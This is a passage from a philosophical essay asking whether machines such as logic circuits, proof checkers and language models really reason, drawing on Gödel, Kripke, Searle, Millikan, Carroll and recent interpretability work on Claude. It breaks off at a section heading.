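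The blogger jacktlab, in *Free will and marble machines*, thinks a logical relation can itself be a cause, and adapts an example of Dennett's to explain why. A machine of tracks and levers flashes green, red or yellow depending on how many marbles someone puts in. The pattern puzzles its owner until he or she finds a code that matches each number of marbles to a string of logical symbols. The machine flashes green for valid formulae, red for invalid ones and yellow for gibberish. Twenty-four marbles stand for "p implies p", and the light goes green. The marbles caused the green light, and so in a way did the person who dropped them in and the person who designed the tracks. jacktlab thinks the formula's validity also caused it, because the physical relationships in the machine encode the logical ones.

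A formula's validity probably doesn't cause the light to turn green. We usually test whether one thing causes another by asking what would happen if it were different, and "p implies p" could not have been invalid. The number of marbles could have been different, and therefore which formula went in, so the physical cause is the arrangement of the marbles. The logic explains something more general, which is why the formulae that turn the light green have anything in common. A list of every collision would show only that each formula turns it green. The logic also explains why some things never happen. For example, no machine, whatever its parts, will find a case in which the bus premises are all true and C is false, because no such case exists.

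### Programs that state relationships

Ordinary programs list steps to carry out, while constraint programs state conditions that an answer must meet and leave a general-purpose solver to find one. People say that a constraint program "solves relationships" instead of following instructions. If that were literally true, the case against the machine might apply only to ordinary programs.

Suppose a depot has three bays and three buses, and each bus needs its own bay. The red bus has to go in bay 2, and the blue bus needs a higher number than the green one. A program written as steps might put the red bus in bay 2, the green bus in bay 1 and the blue bus in bay 3. This works, but the programmer has done all the working out. If the manager moves the red bus to bay 1, the program sends both the red and green buses there.

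A constraint program contains only the conditions. Its solver starts with bays 1, 2 and 3 as possibilities for each bus and crosses out those that cannot be right. Red must be in 2, so the solver crosses out 1 and 3 for red, and 2 for the others. Blue needs a higher number than green, so the solver crosses out 1 for blue and 3 for green. One possibility is left for each bus. If red must be in bay 1 instead, the same solver puts green in 2 and blue in 3 without being rewritten. On harder problems, crossing out may not settle every value. The solver then tries one of the remaining values and goes back if it leads to a contradiction.

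This is a real difference. A solver can handle combinations of conditions that its programmer never considered, and someone looking for reasoning in a machine would find more evidence of it in the solver than in the list of three instructions. But both work by the same kind of causation. The solver is also a program made of steps, and each crossing out is a physical event that causes later ones. Conversely, anyone can describe a list of steps as a constraint. Turing's rule for the three-position wheel, for example, is an equation that the wheel's whole history has to satisfy, and the wheel satisfies it by turning.

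### What no procedure can settle

A machine can always get an answer for statements built from "and", "or" and "not" by going through the table. The table doubles in length with each new letter, so with 300 letters it has more rows than the observable universe has atoms. Solvers avoid most of the rows, but their running time can still grow exponentially on the hardest problems. Computer scientists long assumed that this was unavoidable for problems whose premises each have up to three parts, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could begin to work out what the result means.

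Other limits apply however fast a machine is. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed independently that once statements can include "every" and "some", no procedure can always tell whether a conclusion follows. Turing's proof used an argument about machines, which in its modern form concerns whether a program ever stops. Suppose a program H could tell correctly whether any program stops on any input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The workings of a program can be written as premises and "it stops" as a conclusion, so a general test of whether a conclusion follows could be used as H, and therefore cannot exist either.

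A machine that searches systematically through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows, but it may never finish searching if the conclusion doesn't follow. This limit applies to anyone who works by fixed rules, including a clerk with a pencil. It means that no single method can settle every case, but it doesn't cast doubt on the cases that a method has settled.

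### Lucas's argument from Gödel

Lucas thought a related theorem shows that people are not machines. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statements unprovable. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.) He constructed a formula, usually called G, that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So a consistent system does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

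Gödel's theorem is the basis of an argument that no machine is an adequate model of a mind, however well it does at everything else. The argument is that any machine that does arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, since its operations can be written out as a proof. If the system is consistent, the machine can never produce the system's Gödel sentence, G, as a truth, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.

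An engineer could give the machine G as an extra axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new G. So would a machine with a built-in rule for adding such formulae indefinitely. Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that he does not need to beat them all at once. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must first name one definite machine, and Lucas then finds the formula that defeats it.

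The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if the system is consistent, G is true. A machine with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert G itself, one must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A person therefore does better than the machine only by knowing that the system is consistent. Lucas reports this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. He also reports the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people may be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply.

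Lucas replies to Putnam that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people are selective. They contradict themselves by mistake, and when they notice, they withdraw one of the statements. That describes people fairly, but it doesn't show that the whole body of rules behind someone's mathematical judgements is consistent. Lucas replies to Rogers that people may step outside a system and argue informally for its consistency, and that we have to assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible at all. But his argument needs us to see that we are consistent, not just to assume it. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be contradictory. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building arithmetic on similar principles before Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction in a letter in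 1902.

People have good grounds for believing that a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent, including a proof that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1936. But Gentzen's proof uses principles from outside the system, and a machine equipped with those principles can prove the same thing. Lucas, however, needs a system that captures everything a human mathematician can establish. If such a system existed, it would probably be far too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection that it was consistent.

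Even a successful version of Lucas's argument would leave open whether a machine ever works out what follows from what. He claims only that no machine can do everything a mind does, and he accepts that machines can produce many truths of arithmetic far better than people can. His argument also does not rest on determinism, since he deliberately loosens his definition of a machine to allow random choices.

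### Finding a proof and certifying it

Finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. On a large problem, a solver may make millions of attempts that fail before it reaches a contradiction, but the proof may need only a few of its steps, and someone else can check those without repeating the search. The check is the same whether the proof came from a methodical search, a lucky guess or a neural network.

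Mathematicians increasingly use software to check proofs. Lean is a programming language in which they can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to test every step. Its kernel, a small program, applies fixed rules of inference and rejects any step that breaks them. The kernel is similar in kind to the machine with six relays, but much larger. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean flags the gap. Users can also add new axioms, so anyone relying on a Lean proof needs to check what it assumes.

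OpenAI has published several groups of mathematical results since August 2026, with varying amounts of this checking. The ten in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that month, all came with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry". In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze (2026) wrote that it had no standing to comment on the results themselves, only on how they were guaranteed. This fairly describes what certification offers, since anyone with a computer can rerun the check without knowing the mathematics.

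The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the others may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but he worries that some of the proofs without a Lean check may be seriously wrong.

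Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. A proof checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check in Lean.

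The results that OpenAI announced on 26 October are also at different stages. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves concentrate, and also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the model produced the final proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. Another proves that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so nobody else can check it by either method.

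A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to compare that statement with the claim they care about. If someone types "A or C" into the bus solver where premise 2 should be "not-A or C", the machine will correctly report that C doesn't follow from the premises as typed, which aren't the intended ones. Mathematicians make this kind of mistake too, and Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for a public collection of open problems written in Lean, invites contributors to correct mistranslated statements. The checker is also a physical machine, and Suppes points out that a verification program can itself make errors, which is why people run important computations on different computers with programs by different authors. The checker's rules also need to be consistent. Since Lean's logic includes arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem applies to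 it, so its users rely on grounds outside that logic when they trust its consistency.

The best-known case of a mismatch is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found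 two different proofs. If so, the kernel has checked one proof, and mathematicians still have to check the one in the paper.

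## Does the machine follow the logic, or do only its users see logic in it?

A pocket calculator gives correct answers because engineers built it to, and the marks on its display represent a number only to someone who can read numerals. Someone who denies that machines reason can therefore accept the account of gates, solvers and proof checkers and still say that the logic belongs to the people who design and use them. A music box plays a tune that obeys the rules of harmony because the composer followed those rules, while the box only turns. If a solver is like the music box, it conforms to logic without following it.

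### Popper's question about faulty computers

Karl Popper developed this objection in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. One section, *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, contains a dialogue between an interactionist, who thinks that minds and bodies affect each other, and a physicalist, who thinks that only physical things exist. The interactionist points out that the computer works logically because human minds designed it, using a great deal of logical theory. The physicalist replies that brains have a similar history, since natural selection shaped them, success and failure trained them, and a teacher works on a pupil somewhat as a designer works on a computer.

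Both speakers agree that computers and brains make mistakes. The interactionist then asks what they fall short of when they do. The physicalist tries several answers:

- They fall short of other computers, other brains or books on logic. But these can contain mistakes too.
- They fall short of the principles that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or whether the principles are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist sees that the first answer would concede the point. He says instead that the proper standards are habits of connecting beliefs that have proved useful in the struggle for life.
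- They fall short of a well-built logical computer, whose inputs and outputs define the standard. But that computer may break down, and then its wrong answers would be part of the standard.
- They fall short of what is useful. But a valid inference always passes on truth and does not always pass on usefulness, since "1 = 1" follows validly from the most useful theory in science.

Popper's standard is that a valid inference has no counterexample. He considered this standard abstract and placed it in what he called World 3, the world of theories, arguments and other products of thought, as opposed to the physical World 1. He claimed that a materialist has no right to say that rational argument supports materialism, but he did not claim to have refuted materialism itself. Popper and Eccles (1977) repeat the point in *Dialogue X*, arguing that without independent standards of criticism, every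 theory, including natural selection, is equally an illusion.

Popper is probably right that validity is not a fact about any particular machine or brain. But because this is true of both, it doesn't show that people can reason and machines can't. If an abstract standard can apply to the work of a brain, it isn't obvious why it can't apply to the work of a computer.

The dialogue also leaves out what makes logic the right standard for judging a computer. Unless something does, we can't say that a computer has made a logical mistake, because a stone rolling downhill doesn't conform to logic either, and nobody calls that a mistake.

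### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke showed how hard it is to say what that something is. His *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is mainly about what people mean by their words, but the puzzle is easy to state for a calculator. Suppose that nobody has ever entered a number as large as 57. All its answers so far agree with addition. They also agree with a function that Kripke calls "quus":

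x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Now someone enters 68 and 57. If the display shows 125, the device may be a working adding machine or a faulty "quadding" machine, and if it shows 5, the device may be a working quadding machine or a faulty adding machine. Feser (2012) concludes in *Kripke contra computationalism* that we cannot tell from a computer's behaviour alone which output is the malfunction.

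The obvious response is to look inside the calculator. Suppose it adds column by column, as children do on paper, and uses the same parts for each column. For 68 and 57 it gets 15 from the units, writes 5 and carries 1, then gets 12 from the tens. A quadding machine would need an extra part to compare each input with 57, and this calculator has no such part. Its design is a good reason to predict 125, and explains its past answers better than quaddition does. But Kripke's sceptic can reply that the calculator might be a quadding machine whose comparing part somebody forgot to install, so its construction determines what it will do but not what it should do.

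We also can't settle which program a machine follows by asking what it would do if it never malfunctioned. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, which draws on a transcript of a 1984 lecture by Kripke, calls Kripke's reply to this idea the most crucial point in the lecture. "The device is malfunctioning" is short for "the device is malfunctioning if we consider it as an implementation of this program", though it looks like a physical description. Physics may be able to show that the calculator departs from the program for quaddition and keeps to the program for addition, but it can't show which program we should judge the calculator by.

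The same difficulty arises when a machine makes errors regularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a man who always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. We want to say that he adds badly. But if his habits alone fixed what he meant by "plus", we would have to say he is perfectly good at some other operation. We can also ask whether a calculator with a broken carrying mechanism is adding badly or performing some other operation correctly.

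In practice, we decide whether a machine has made a mistake by asking what its manufacturer intended. Kripke therefore imagined a device that fell from the sky, so that there would be nobody to ask. His argument supports the objection better than Popper's does, because it implies that even a machine's mistakes are mistakes only relative to what somebody meant it to do.

But no human engineer designed the brain, so, as Burgess puts it, the brain is a piece of meat that we can regard as implementing many different programs. A person, unlike a calculator, can say "I am adding". Kripke's sceptic replies that the person has also used the word "adding" on only a limited range of numbers, and so may have meant quadding all along. The philosopher Paul Boghossian points out that such arguments apply to anything with content, mental or not. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything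 "insane and intolerable".

Someone who uses the puzzle against machines therefore needs a fact that determines which rule people follow and that no machine could share. One proposal is that meaning addition by "plus" is a state of mind that nothing more basic explains. Kripke thought this desperate, though several philosophers, including Boghossian, defend something like it. The proposal is consistent, but it doesn't by itself specify which things can be in such a state, so it cannot show that machines never are.

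Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem the puzzle is for the idea of a computer. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor addition to the standard account of computing a function avoids Kripke's charge of circularity. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, thinks that without a solution we may never know exactly what computers are.

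### Searle's two claims

John Searle made his best-known argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and baskets of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the shapes, follows the rules and hands back characters that make excellent answers, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough for meaning, so running a program, which does nothing else, is not enough either.

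Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, but would still not understand Chinese. A critic can still say that the process he carries out understands Chinese, even if the man himself does not. Critics also proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle said that the cameras would only give the man more symbols to look up.

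In a 1990 lecture, "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", Searle went further and claimed that computation itself depends on an observer. Physics describes voltages and movements, he argued, and a voltage is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one. He thought that, with enough ingenuity, someone could match some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him to the steps of the word processor WordStar.

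The wall example is weaker than it looks, because a person can match the wall's molecules with a run of WordStar only after the fact, and the match doesn't show what would have happened if the typist had pressed a different key. The relay machine for the bus problem, by contrast, changes its answer when its builder removes a premise that the conclusion needs. This dependence is a physical fact about the machine, and most philosophers who think computation is real require something like it for a system to count as computing.

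Searle still has a point about labels, since nothing inside a circuit determines whether it computes "and" or "or", but its connections to the outside world narrow the choice. Suppose a lift's motor runs only if the switches on its inner and outer doors are both closed, and shutting a door closes its switch. One engineer says that the motor runs if the inner door and the outer door are shut, and another says that it stays off if the inner door or the outer door is open. The first has described an "and" and the second an "or", but both have correctly described the same arrangement. An engineer who thought that a closed switch stood for an open door would be wrong, whatever convention he preferred.

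Causal-role theories of content extend this idea. They hold that a symbol gets its meaning from how it interacts with other symbols, with what the system detects and with what the system does. For example, if a system is given X and Y joined by a symbol, along with the denial of X, and it produces Y, that symbol has part of the role of "or". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Piantadosi and Hill have applied one such theory, Gilbert Harman's conceptual role semantics, to language models.

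Causal role alone has trouble explaining error, however. Suppose chewing gum holds the switch closed while the lift's inner door is open. We want to say that the switch misrepresents the door as shut. But since either a shut door or gum can close the switch, we could equally say that it represents "shut or gummed up", and does so correctly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that dogs usually cause but that a horse causes in bad light. Something has to make the state a false representation of a dog rather than a true representation of "a dog or a badly lit horse". The builder's purpose settles what the lift's switch represents, but it seems that nothing could settle what the brain state represents unless there can be purposes without a builder.

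### Purposes that come from a history

Ruth Millikan thinks the purpose of a biological mechanism is whatever earlier mechanisms of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. Whether a heart is working therefore depends on whether it pumps, not on whether it makes a noise.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, applies this to rules. A male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. The biologists Collett and Land found that he doesn't turn towards the female. His turn depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it moves:

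turn = angle of the image − (its angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°.

If the female's image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, the sum is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, and the male turns through 130 degrees. Nobody supposes he has the formula in mind. The rule works because females are about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, and males accelerate at a steady rate.

Now suppose that no successful male ever met an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction. Then ancestral males' successes also fit what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which is the same as the hoverfly rule except that it requires the male to do nothing at those speeds. This is Kripke's puzzle applied to hoverflies. Millikan replies that the exception isn't needed to explain why ancestral males caught females. They did so because their turns led to an interception.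 Similarly, a fur-lined red coat keeps its owner warm because of its lining, not its colour. Even if every male had a blind spot at those speeds, a male that sat still would be failing to follow the hoverfly rule, not following the quoverfly rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same point about arithmetic, that following the rule for quus is not why our predecessors survived.

A purpose of this kind can also be new. Rats inherit a rule of avoiding the taste of anything they fall ill after eating. If a rat is the first in history to fall ill after eating soap, it acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, because that purpose follows from the rule and what happened to the rat. This is so even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Millikan can use this to explain how a learned rule covers cases no one has met before, including sums with numbers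 above 57.

Fred Dretske gave learning a more direct role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose an internal state of an animal indicates that a predator is near, and the animal learns to flee when it is in that state. On Dretske's account, the state's chemistry moves the animal's legs each time, but the state came to control the legs because of what it indicated. This partly answers the worry that a thought's content makes no difference to its effects.

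One objection comes from Burgess, who says, in setting out the background to Kripke's lecture, that after Darwin we can say what the heart does but not what it is for. Millikan could concede the word "purpose", since she needs only a factual difference between what a mechanism did that kept it in existence and what else it did. A harder objection is that her reply to the quoverfly rule assumes, as she admits, that the exception is a real complication and not just one in our language. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar assumption when he said that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding. Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness covers both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions. Still, anyone who uses ordinary scientific explanation makes some assumption of this kind, so we are not making it only for machines.

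Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy talks and calculates exactly as the man would, but on Millikan's theory none of its states is about anything. In Landau and Keren's account, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that the copy's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire some as the copy interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback.

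### Whether training is such a history

A conventional calculator gets its purpose from its designers, but that purpose is a fact about the calculator's history and doesn't depend on who is looking at it now. If everyone forgot what calculators were for, one with a broken mechanism that couldn't carry digits when adding would still have failed at the job people built it to do. So the objection that people designed the calculator is separate from the objection that people interpret it, and only the second makes the logic depend on a present observer.

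A neural network is a different case, because nobody writes its rules. During training, an algorithm makes many small changes to the network's connections and keeps those that improve its score. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to ask what counts as success for such a network. On that theory, a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to stabilise it. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

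Williams separates two stages in the training of a language model. In pre-training, the algorithm rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text, even when that text is false. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, pre-training would still reward the answer "Warsaw" because that is what people would write. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. Truth can have some influence at this stage because people usually prefer true answers to false ones, but flattery can also affect their preferences.

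*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also holds that learning may be enough to give internal states meaning, without anything like natural selection, but that having the function of predicting text is not enough for those states to refer to the world. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is more doubtful. It points out that language models became highly sophisticated without anything like the perception, development or evolution that we think gave animals their representations. It argues that the evidence is consistent with models' states tracking regularities in text rather than content, though it does not claim to prove this. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) defends an intermediate view, that models may refer to things derivatively, through the language of people who have dealt with those things.

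Much of this dispute concerns words for objects. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to mean anything by "coconut". The example is less troubling for logic and arithmetic, because nobody encounters the number 125 as a physical object, and the evidence that someone understands "or" is largely how they use it.

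Some recent training also rewards correct answers directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model of January 2025 partly on mathematical problems whose final answers a program could check. The algorithm strengthened some ways of calculating because they led to correct answers. On Shea's and Millikan's accounts, that history sets a standard for the model much as the hoverfly's history does for the hoverfly, and a way of calculating that later gives 5 for 68 plus 57 has failed by that standard. The standard also applies to a fresh copy of the model, just as the hoverfly's applies to a young one that has never chased anything.

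A learner can have purposes of its own even when someone else chose what to reward. Teachers choose what to reward in pupils, and Millikan gives the example of a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. The trainer had his own reasons for teaching it, but riding is also one of the dog's purposes, because the dog's own ability to learn made riding its way of getting dinner. A language model doesn't need dinner, and some philosophers think that only a living thing, for which outcomes can be good or bad, has purposes of its own. This is a real difference between the poodle and the model, but it concerns whether anything matters to the system. A system to which nothing matters could still have a history that separates its correct steps from its errors.

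A network's training history doesn't guarantee that it learned the rule its trainers wanted. A model might earn its rewards by recognising familiar problems, in which case training stabilised recognition rather than inference. Landau and Keren argue that similar patterns of activity in different models don't by themselves show what those patterns represent, and that researchers need to find out how other parts of the model use them. So an answer for any particular model depends partly on what researchers find in its circuits.

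### Carroll's regress

Even if some machines' symbols have content, and the machines move from premises to conclusions that follow, a critic can still say that a machine only makes the step, while a reasoner sees that it is justified. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll showed why it is difficult to make seeing this a requirement for reasoning.

The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to accept that if those two premises are true, the sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts this, and Achilles writes it down as a third premise. Then the Tortoise asks why he should accept the conclusion now. It seems he needs a fourth premise, that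 if the first three are true, the sides are equal. Each new premise calls for another in the same way, and Achilles is still writing them down months later.

If every inference needed another premise to endorse it, nobody could infer anything. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is something the reasoner has to follow in going from premises to conclusion, not another statement to accept. Similarly, somebody could add a relay to the bus machine to stand for "if A or B is true and A is false, then B is true". Turning it on would achieve nothing unless a connection led from it to the relay for B, and that connection would then serve as the rule.

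So a machine may still be reasoning when it takes some steps because of how it is built, without first consulting a reason to take them, since people must do this too. But Carroll's story doesn't prove that every built-in step is an inference. The anxious man at the bus stop inferred nothing, though he also went from premises to a conclusion without consulting a further premise.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

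Boghossian has proposed a condition, which he calls the taking condition, that would exclude the anxious man. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, lists other versions, in which the thinker must regard the premises as implying the conclusion or as good reasons for it.

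Wright (2012) objects to Boghossian's claim that inferring ends in judging the conclusion true. We can also infer from a supposition, or from a statement we believe is false in order to show that it is false. The bus machine does the second when it starts from the denial of C, so its lack of belief in that starting point wouldn't show that it isn't inferring.

Whether the taking condition excludes machines depends on what "taking" is. If it is an explicit, conscious thought that the premises support the conclusion, the condition excludes the bus machine, but it also excludes much human reasoning. Boghossian himself discusses someone who learns that it has rained and automatically concludes that the streets are wet, without thinking about whether the premise supports the conclusion. He also discusses children playing hide-and-seek, who draw conclusions from a glimpse of a bicycle and may be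 too young to have the idea of one statement supporting another.

If taking is an ordinary belief that the premises support the conclusion, it needn't be conscious, but Carroll's regress returns, because the belief has to combine with the premises to produce the conclusion, and that looks like another inference. A machine could also store a sentence saying that its premises support its conclusion, but this wouldn't persuade anyone that the machine reasons.

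Boghossian also sees a regress if taking means following a rule. He thinks that to follow a rule, a person must work out what it requires in the present case, which is itself an inference.

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress by proposing that someone implicitly takes premises to support a conclusion when a rule built into the mind's architecture guides the step from one to the other. This covers the wet streets and probably the children. It doesn't automatically include the bus machine, because it requires the states involved to be mental representations with parts, like sentences. But if a machine's states have content, which was the issue in the dispute about training, nothing else in this version seems to exclude the machine.

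*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition and proposes a different test. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". It is similarly absurd to say "It has rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", and a good theory of inference should explain why. This suggests another way to understand taking, as a readiness to give up the conclusion if one finds that the premises don't support it. The anxious man lacks this readiness, because proof that he had misread the timetable would leave him anxious and ready to believe the next bad thing.

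The bus machine also fails, because its relays stay on even if the premises later change. Other machines pass, such as the "truth maintenance system" that the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979. This program records which premises each conclusion depends on and withdraws the conclusion if one of them is removed. A critic may require more, such as the ability to notice that a rule is bad. But many adults can do that only occasionally, and small children perhaps not at all, so a stricter condition excludes more human inferences.

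The remaining option is that taking is a conscious experience of one thing following from another, even without any explicit thought. This may fit the person who sees that the streets must be wet, and it would exclude any machine that isn't conscious. It would also mean that a mathematician who goes to bed with a problem and wakes up with the solution did not infer it in her sleep, which some philosophers would accept. But determinism has no bearing on this condition, so a conscious deterministic machine, if there could be one, might meet it.

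## What happens inside a language model when it appears to reason?

Suppose someone tells a language model that the bus is late whenever a lorry is blocking the bridge, and that a lorry is blocking it now. The model prints "The bus is late." It may have combined the two premises, or it may have relied only on which words tend to occur together, since stories about blocked bridges often mention late buses. Researchers can tell these processes apart by changing the problem until the two would give different answers, or by examining the steps between the prompt and the output.

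A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass as lists of numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This choice may involve chance, but the calculation of the probabilities normally does not. Anyone who runs the model can record or change the numbers in that calculation. When the calculation is deterministic, a researcher can rerun a prompt with one internal state altered and know that any change in the probabilities was caused by the alteration.

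### Tracing and altering internal states

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature from the texts that activate it. For instance, they counted a feature that responded to text about law and government in Texas as a "Texas" feature.

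They then drew a graph of how the active features raise or lower one another between the prompt and the answer. Since the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or boosted the activity corresponding to a group of features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They finalized their labels before measuring the effects.

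The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The graphs also don't explain why attention, an important part of the model that moves information from one position in the text to another, moves the information it does. So the results show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

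### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph contained both an indirect route and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for naming a capital, promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

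Their most informative test used a similar prompt about Oakland, which is in California. They took the California features from that prompt and activated them in the prompt about Dallas, while suppressing the Texas features. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this. The model's intermediate state affected its answer in the way a person's belief about which state Dallas is in would affect their conclusion, and when the researchers replaced it, the answer changed to match the replacement. This helps answer the objection about the hurricane on page 5, that what a thought is about may make no more difference to its effects than a page number does. The internal states for Texas and California carry information about different things, and their effects differ accordingly. The numbers in the model fully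 account for the answer, as a critic can still point out, but training arranged them so that internal states carrying different information have different effects, which is what answering the objection requires.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. So an experimenter can separately change the operation and the word it applies to, much as a logician can change "and" to "or" without changing the statements it joins. But the synonym swap needed six times the normal activity, and a change that strong could produce effects that don't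 occur when the model runs normally.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

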